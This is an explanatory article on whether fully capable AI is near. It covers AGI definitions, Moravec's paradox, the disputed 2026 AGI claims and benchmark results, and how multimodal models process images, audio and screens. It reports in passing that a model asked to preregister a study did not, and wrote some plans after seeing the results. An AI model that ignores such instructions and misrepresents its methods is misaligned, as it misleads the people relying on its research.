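# Is Fully Capable AI Near? What Multimodal Models and Robotics Show

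## What would count as fully capable AI?

Fully capable AI means artificial intelligence that can do all the mental and physical work that people do, at the level of a competent human. The better-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. People often use the two terms interchangeably in everyday speech, but most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so a system could meet them without being able to change a tap washer.

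Much of the disagreement about how near fully capable AI is comes from the gap between computer work and physical work. Computer work consists of tasks that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as drafting a contract, finding a fault in a program or booking freight. Physical work requires moving or handling things. Someone can consistently expect AI to take over nearly all computer work within a few years and plumbers to stay busy for decades.

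### Models, robots and the words for them

The systems at issue are neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers set by training the program on examples. A large multimodal model is a single large neural network that takes in several kinds of input, such as text, images, sound and video. It handles all of them as tokens, which are pieces of words, patches of images or slices of sound. Its output also consists of tokens.

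A robot also needs a policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Today the policy is usually a trained network. Suppose a robot arm, a jointed limb with motors, has to put a mug in a dishwasher. The policy receives a camera picture and the current joint angles, and outputs a small movement. The arm moves, the picture changes, and the cycle repeats until the arm has placed the mug in the rack or dropped it. The gripper or hand at the end of the arm, which touches the mug, is called the end effector. A humanoid is a robot shaped roughly like a person. Humanoids get most of the publicity, but arms are far more common. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers built about 570,000 robotic arms and about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

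Nearly every robot experiment uses two more terms, "zero-shot" and "success rate." A robot attempts a task zero-shot when it has had no examples of that task and no training on it. The success rate is the share of attempts that the robot completes, so seven mugs racked in ten tries gives 70%. Some researchers instead report a score that also gives credit for partial progress, such as lifting the mug and then dropping it. A robot can earn a decent score without ever finishing the task, so scores and success rates are not comparable.

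### Definitions that cover thinking only

AGI originally covered more than mental tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), which surveys past definitions, quotes an early one under which AGI would be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001 onwards, defining it as human-level performance on cognitive tasks.

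Legg now uses a scale, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* summarises from an interview. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony, and superintelligence lies beyond that. To pass the test Legg proposes, a system must first complete a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. The second stage makes the test much harder than the word "minimal" suggests. Elsewhere Legg has set the bar at "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", which, like his scale, leaves out physical work. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus criticises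 this wording as a quiet change from the meaning he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier.

Other definitions on this side differ mainly in whom they compare AI with. *A Definition of AGI* requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and breaks these down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human mental abilities. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, compares AI with most human experts on "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

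The most exacting of these definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against how people performed in 2025, and at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote instead uses the wording "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which sets a higher human standard but a looser requirement for how many tasks the system must cover. The forecast is for the year in which more than half of the institute's panel will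 agree that AGI exists, so it is partly a forecast of opinion.

"Non-physical" also covers more work than "on a computer". A teacher's job is mainly non-physical, but much of it happens in a classroom. Mollick's definition excludes that part of the job, while the institute's appears to include it.

### Definitions that include physical work

Older tests often counted a wider range of abilities as part of intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists two that require more than desk work. Under Goertzel's "robot college student test", a robot would have to enrol at a human university, take classes as other students do and get its degree. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", in which machines would have to do the jobs that people do for pay.

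The forecasting site Metaculus, where members put probabilities on future events, runs two questions, one about AI that falls short of full capability and one about AI that reaches it. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), involves only computer work. The system must pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. It must also resolve ambiguous pronouns with at least 90% accuracy, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam from images of the pages, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen.

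The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires robotic abilities. According to the criteria as reproduced in Mantic's *When will the first general AI system*, the system must have "general robotic capabilities". Given suitable actuators (the motors and grippers that move things) and human-readable instructions, it must autonomously and satisfactorily assemble a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4 1:8 scale automobile model" or something equivalent. The Turing test is also harder. It lasts two hours, includes images and audio as well as text, and has judges who are instructed to unmask the machine.

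The widest definitions come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour as arriving when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude cases in which being human is itself the point, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Neither definition exempts physical work, and the survey's separate list of milestones includes folding laundry, wiring a house and the whole job of a surgeon. Both definitions also require more than full capability, since a machine that did every job exactly as well as a competent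 person, at the same price, would not meet them.

In the latest round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers put even odds on machines beating people at every task by 2042 and on machines being able to do every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). This gap is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. It was even wider in earlier rounds, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for it. They do note that the questions leading up to the two forecasts differed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to make forecasts for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably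 led people to choose a later year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests instead that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability. The instruction about feasibility formally excludes deployment, though some respondents may have considered it anyway.

Definitions differ in how well an AI must perform and how much work it must cover. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats these as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Even the modest phrase "match humans at most tasks" doesn't specify which tasks count or which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out.

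### Moravec's paradox

The usual reason for expecting physical work to come later is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. In chess, for example, an inexpensive program can choose moves that beat a grandmaster, but it is harder to build a machine that picks up the bishop and sets it down on the right square.

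Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make these skills highly refined. People think they are simple because they use them without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because humans are new to it and not very good at it. If that is right, engineers should find the older skills the hardest to copy.

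In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) thinks this evolutionary explanation captures something important but needs revising. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore expects a skill to be hard for machines when it is old and when doing it better brought a large advantage in survival and reproduction. He estimates that the human genome holds around 400 megabytes and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, so genes cannot store the brain's learned settings. Evolution must instead have refined the brain's design and its way of learning. Erdil thinks the pattern surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand out. Everyone walks and grasps about equally well, whereas the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones.

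The forecast is that AI will automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. Teachers and pharmacists work in person but are not in the late group, because their jobs need no special dexterity. Erdil calls this picture speculative and says it rests on less evidence than one would like.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further, arguing in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has ever tested the claim. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. AI researchers discuss only the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to see an inverse relation. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, or hard for both,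 such as predicting stock prices. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for AI. Machines first mastered it in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and progress has been much slower in open-ended fields such as law. His best counterexample is computer vision, once a standard illustration of the paradox. Performance improved sharply around 2012, after researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips, although the main ideas behind those networks predated Moravec's book.

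The sampling objection defeats the paradox as a law about all possible tasks. It has less force for paid work, because researchers did not choose what people do for a living, and official lists of those tasks exist. One is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue, which could supply the sample for a proper test. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 tasks from it and had experienced workers judge how well AI did them, but they kept only tasks that a language model could handle as text, so their results cannot show whether the physical tasks are harder. Vision stayed hard for more than twenty years after Moravec wrote, then improved very quickly. The paradox may be a fair guide to which kind of work AI will be able to do later, but it does not indicate how much later.

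### A plumber's day under each definition

Consider a plumber with one call to make. In the morning she writes a quote, orders a valve and sends an overdue invoice, all computer work. At the house she asks the customer when the damp patch appeared, explains why the cheaper repair will not last and agrees a price. This is social work, and where it belongs depends on whether it could go through a phone or a screen. Then she lies on her back under a sink, feels for the leak with her fingertips, frees a seized joint without cracking the old pipe behind it, and fits the valve. Read strictly, the definitions divide her day like this:

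| Definition | Quote, order, invoice | Talk with the customer | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI, in The Decoder | Counts | Counts | Left out |
| Mollick, in One Useful Thing | Counts | Left out | Left out |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Left out, as the occupation is mainly physical | Left out | Left out |
| Harder Metaculus question, in Mantic | No direct test | Two-hour conversation as a stand-in | Model car as a stand-in |
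| Both AI Impacts definitions, in Grace and colleagues | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Whether AI that can do "her job" is near depends on the definition. Mollick, writing about the newest models in the autumn of 2026, answers "almost", but his definition covers only the morning's paperwork. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were asked about AI that could do the whole day's work, and they forecast a 50% chance of it by 2042 or 2098, depending on the question.

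Nursing is harder to classify. A nurse updates charts and checks prescriptions for interactions, which is computer work. She calms frightened patients and notices when they are playing down their pain. She also turns patients in bed, dresses wounds and finds veins. Whether nursing is a "primarily non-physical occupation" is a matter of judgement, so two members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

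The model car also may not represent physical work in general well, though it is the only item in the Metaculus criteria quoted above that requires hands. A kit comes with instructions and new parts made to fit, whereas the joint under the sink is corroded and partly hidden, and no manual describes the previous plumber's repairs.

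## Do the strongest models of 2026 already qualify?

In September 2026 two technology executives declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Pressed by reporters, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified. He then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". He had already said so in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* He then cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot, which suspects that both of his declarations were mainly a way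 to sell chips.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, comes fairly close to measuring this, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval score for Astra in the launch announcement or the accompanying safety document. Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that the launch page itself does not claim that Astra is AGI. The claim also has no contractual effect now, because in April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the condition that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would end once it reached AGI.

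### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. It says none of them is generally accepted. It lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for the oldest test, Turing's imitation game, and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Several other tests involve physical work, including the robot student test, benchmarks for robots and driverless cars, and Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

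Most of the direct evidence on Astra comes from tests that a model can take at a computer. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. A Fortune journalist who compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post found five figures that had changed after publication, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The reported hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

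Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the proof holds up, it is better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of Astra's abilities.

The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* It separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. Many of the gaps in the comparison are missing tests, so they do not show whether Astra would pass.

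### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The most disputed result is Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the benchmark is designed to test learning more than knowledge. A model enters an abstract, turn-based game it has never seen, without instructions. It has to try moves to find out what they do, infer the rules, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

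When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the top models scored below 1%. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Less than six months later, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

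The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the moves it chooses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it decides to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this to a person remembering what they have just tried. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

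| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored almost full marks at every effort setting when it kept its earlier reasoning. With only its notes, its score depended heavily on effort, but more effort didn't always help, since "none" did better than "low". Astra was evidently capable of playing the games well, so its difficulty under the Standard harness was probably in keeping track of its own work.

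Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. Human players kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to their conditions. The Standard harness is better for ranking models because it gives every company's model the same interface. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness too. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That warning does not fit this benchmark very well, because ARC Prize says the two harnesses differ in what the model retains.

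With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. But the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, says the benchmark measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He doubts there will ever be a single test for something general.

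### An expert sets the assignments

In November 2026, Mollick tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 more informally, giving it several demanding assignments before its public launch and judging the results himself. In One Useful Thing, he describes one that went almost perfectly. He asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, a task for which, as far as he could tell, there were no public instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

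The other assignments were less clear-cut. Mollick told the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would pay for poor work.

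Mollick also asked the model for original research. It studied what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company, and estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick rates the design above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but he does not think the paper is publishable as it stands. The paper is 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also told the model to preregister the study by publicly committing to a hypothesis and method in advance, but it did not, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

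In a third project, the model recreated a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game in which the user rang bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it did not detect any of them itself.

Mollick calls this unevenness "jagged". He thinks the gaps now mainly concern taste and judgement, such as knowing when a paper is too long, rather than simple errors or invented facts. He admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether the model or his instructions fell short. His trial is more useful for showing how the work falls short than for estimating how often, because he picked the tasks, no human expert did the same ones for comparison, and nobody, including Mollick, has fully checked the research results.

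### Tests that resemble whole jobs

Models tend to score lower as tests become more like jobs, which require more than answering exam questions. Astra completed 41.4% of AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. That is more than double the 18.1% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still far below Astra's results in mathematics.

The Remote Labor Index goes further by testing AI on real commissions. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, in fields including architecture, animation and audio. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. In the latest published results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*,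 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index began, less than a year earlier.

Part of that rise may come from a better set-up. In the latest round, a second AI criticised each draft before the evaluators saw it, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. But Fable 5 is older than Astra and Fable 5.2, so the newest models would probably score higher.

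The failures resemble those that Mollick describes, but some are cruder. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was malformed. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which rated GPT-5.5 almost three times as highly as the human evaluators did. The Center says this happened because the judge could not operate professional software reliably and so missed faults that appear only when someone opens the files. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

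Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, observe that tasks in the index are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelance architect also has to find clients, work out what they want and adapt when they change their minds. An anecdote in Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) suggests how AI can fail at more open-ended work. A San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

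In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that would capture more of this. A judge designs several days of remote work and does not reveal it beforehand. The AI might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout, and it passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng thinks companies tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and keeping the task secret would prevent this. The training period would also show whether a model can learn a job over several days. Ng offered the test as an idea for a competition and gave no results.

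### The sceptics and the replies to them

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang within hours that he had given "no evidence and no definitions". In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes Marcus as saying of Astra that multiple reports suggest "a genuine advance". Marcus also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and Astra seems to construct them. In the ARC games, Astra recorded rules and plans in its own algebraic shorthand. But to judge whether AGI has arrived, Marcus points to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set out for a bet. The two regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of AGI.

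*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It notes that he helped develop an earlier definition and then turned to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the list, since a test that most people would fail cannot show whether a machine matches people. It does not answer Marcus's complaint about Huang, who offered no standard.

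The earlier definition does not establish that Astra qualifies either. *A Definition of AGI* scores models in ten equally weighted cognitive domains. It gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, but its published results do not cover Astra, which came much later. The most serious weakness it found was in storing long-term memories. A model with no long-term memory could still score 90%, even though it would be hard to work with.

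Forrester's case for calling Astra an early form of AGI has the same weakness. According to Diario TI, its analysts point out that Astra learns, collaborates and builds tools, but they concede that the learning they observed lasts only for a single session and that its collaboration is unreliable. Most jobs require people to retain what they learn from one day to the next.

Joscha Bach, a researcher who promoted the idea of AGI early on, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for simple queries. This objection counts against Astra under ARC Prize's definition, which includes efficiency, but less so under definitions that consider only what a system can do. Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only things he could do himself, though faster. Under a definition based on ordinary human ability, that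 comparison with himself counts strongly in Astra's favor.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes the opposite view and says AGI arrived with the first large language models, several years before Huang and Brockman said it had. He argues that learning to predict text gave these models abilities nobody had specifically trained, so users could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks.

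### Which definitions come close

On this evidence, the strongest models meet Agüera y Arcas's definition, which requires breadth but not much skill. They nearly meet Mollick's, and they show the gaps in judgement he describes. They also look close to Legg's minimal AGI on many separate tasks, since it requires only what most people can typically do. But weak long-term memory is the sort of flaw that the months of adversarial testing he proposes should expose.

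Models are further from meeting the stricter definitions for computer work. OpenAI's charter requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model that matches professionals on about a sixth of freelance projects does not meet that standard, even allowing for progress since that result. It is further still from the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, which is the 90th-percentile professional.

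None of the computer tests shows that a model meets definitions that include physical work, such as those used by AI Impacts and the harder Metaculus question. In late November 2026, researchers had nine models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, control a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

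## How do multimodal models see and hear, and where do they fail?

To load a washing machine, a robot first has to find the drum, the door and the shirt in a camera picture. A large multimodal model uses a transformer for this, as it does for text. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and updates each one with information from the others. Pictures and sounds therefore have to become vectors before the model can use them.

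### From picture to tokens

The software can cut an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 = 196 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 588 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a matrix of learned weights to get one vector per patch, then adds a signal for the patch's position. Without that signal, the model could not distinguish the image from one with the same patches in a different order.

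In most designs, the vectors then go through a vision encoder, a network that relates the patches to one another so that it can recognize a rim in one patch and a handle in the next as parts of a mug. The vectors then enter the transformer in a single sequence with the words. If the user asks whether the mug is empty, the model can connect the word "mug" with the patches that show it.

Detailed images take a lot of computation to process, because doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches. A 4K computer screen, at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, would produce about 42,000 patches. Developers therefore shrink large images, cut them into tiles or merge neighbouring patches. Shrinking loses detail. If a 4K screen were reduced to 224 pixels across, a 30-pixel icon would be less than two pixels wide.

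Models usually process video as still frames sampled at intervals. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, a minute of video comes to 60 × 256 = 15,360 tokens. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro can process up to three hours of video. Three hours at this rate would be about 2.8 million tokens, but the model accepts only about one million, so long videos require fewer frames or fewer tokens per frame.

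Much of the scene never reaches the model. A mug that slips off a kitchen counter hits the floor in less than half a second, so the whole fall can happen between two frames. A single image doesn't measure depth directly, so the model has to estimate distance from cues such as size and overlap. The model also receives no touch data, and pixels don't record how heavy the mug is or how firmly a hand is holding it.

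### Attached encoders and native training

The cheaper way to build a multimodal model is to start with a trained language model and attach a vision encoder. A small connecting network converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can use, and developers then train the combined model on pictures paired with questions and answers.

The encoder often comes from contrastive training, a method that OpenAI's CLIP made popular in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. One network turned images into vectors and another turned captions into vectors. Training made the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. This works very well for recognising what a picture shows. But a caption such as "a dog on a beach" omits which way the dog is facing and how far it is from the water, so training does little to make the encoder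 preserve these details. If the encoder drops them, the language model cannot recover them.

The alternative is to train one model on text, images, sound and video from the start, so that all its weights adapt to all of them. Google has described its Gemini models this way since 2023. This native training costs more, and the model still misses what happens between video frames. The two approaches overlap, since a natively trained model may still contain an encoder. Companies publish few details about their newest models, so it is hard to know how much either design contributes to the scores below.

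Some multimodal models accept more kinds of data than they can produce. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model for robots that accepts text, images, video and audio in any mixture but outputs only text, so something else has to turn that text into movement.

### Sound and live speech

Models process sound in a similar way. A microphone records air pressure thousands of times a second. Software usually cuts the recording into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice contains at different pitches. An encoder then turns groups of slices into vectors. Sound takes fewer tokens than video. If a model uses 25 tokens for each second of sound, a minute of speech takes 1,500, about a tenth of the total for the minute of video above.

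Older voice assistants used one program to transcribe speech, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. The language model that wrote the reply received only the words, without any sarcastic tone or frightened pause. If a customer held the phone up to a hissing pipe, the transcript would probably be blank. A model that takes in sound directly can use all of this, whether its developers attached an audio encoder to a language model or trained it on sound from the start.

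Live conversation adds a time limit. People typically start replying about a fifth of a second after the other person stops, which leaves little time for the long reasoning that improves a model's answers. The model also has to judge whether a pause is the end of a sentence. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists live-speech models separately from the main Gemini models. One of them, from September 2026, has "Live" and "Live Extended Thinking" versions, which suggests that speed and careful reasoning are still hard to combine.

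### Screens and documents

Computer work depends on reading screens. Each item in the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark pairs a full screenshot of professional software, such as Photoshop or AutoCAD, with an instruction, and the model has to point to the right button or menu entry. The ScreenSpot-Pro website lists 604 icons and 977 pieces of text as targets. Many are tiny and in crowded layouts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 92.7% on this test and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%, both without tools for, say, enlarging part of the screen. No human score seems to exist. Astra still missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets. If every click in a task were this hard, and the misses were independent, Astra would get ten in a row right about 47% of the time. But real tasks include many easier clicks, and a model can often detect a miss and try again.

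Many of the misses happen because models don't examine the screen closely enough. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained small models to narrow their focus to a region of the screen step by step. One of them, built from a general model that scored 26.8%, scored 11.9 points higher.

Models also read text better than they locate it. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on documents. The model scored 84.7% for transcribing text but only 46.5% for marking where the text was on the page. Roboflow ran it at low reasoning effort, so these are probably not its best scores.

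XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests long tasks rather than single clicks. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model must file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF, finding the receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records and recovering the employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain, and the model is supposed to ask the user when the evidence conflicts.

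In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks and scored 54.8% with credit for partial progress. *OSWorld 2.0* broke down some models' results by task length, and none of those models completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The models could generally handle the buttons and menus, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. In an audio-mixing task, a model noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of files, which filled the disk.

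*OSWorld 2.0* gives no human success rate, but two annotators worked through every task to confirm that it could be completed. For the older OSWorld tasks, which take a person about two minutes, gentic.news cites a human baseline of 72.4%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% on them in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. So models had overtaken people on short computer tasks but still failed most long ones.

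A computer-use score also reflects skills other than vision. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on OSWorld 2.0 on code, files and direct connections to programs, which let it avoid much of the clicking. That is fine for an employer who only wants an expense claim filed, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model would cope in a kitchen, where it couldn't use those methods.

### Spatial layout

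VSI-Bench tests whether a model can work out the layout of a room from a video. It has about 5,000 questions on 288 indoor walk-throughs. A model might have to count the chairs, estimate the size of the room, or say whether the fridge would be to the left of someone standing at the stove and facing the table. People answer such questions by building a mental map as they watch.

*On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports average scores of 52.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49.1% for GPT-5 on spatial tasks. Scores varied widely by task. Gemini scored 71.3% on the size of objects, which a model can partly guess from knowing how big a fridge usually is, but only 35.6% on distances between objects and 42.4% on relative direction, where general knowledge helps much less. GPT-5 scored 33.0% on planning a route.

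The gap between people and models is wider on *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025), a set of entirely human-written questions about layout, motion, planning and prediction. People scored 96.4%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 37.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.6%.

*OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of spatial questions about video, identifies spatial reasoning, rather than perception or language, as the models' main weakness. They can recognise the sofa and the door but struggle to combine successive views into one layout. Asking models to reason step by step in words, which helps with mathematics, made results on VSI-Bench worse. Models given extra training on spatial questions still did poorly on new kinds of question.

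More encouragingly, *ViSRA* (2026) added a spatial-reasoning agent to a small open model, which then scored 52.2% on VSI-Bench without extra spatial training, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest gains were in direction, route planning and the order in which objects appeared. But giving models 3D information did not meaningfully improve their results on *MMSI-Video-Bench*, so the approach may be suited specifically to VSI-Bench's questions, most of which come from templates.

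### Long video

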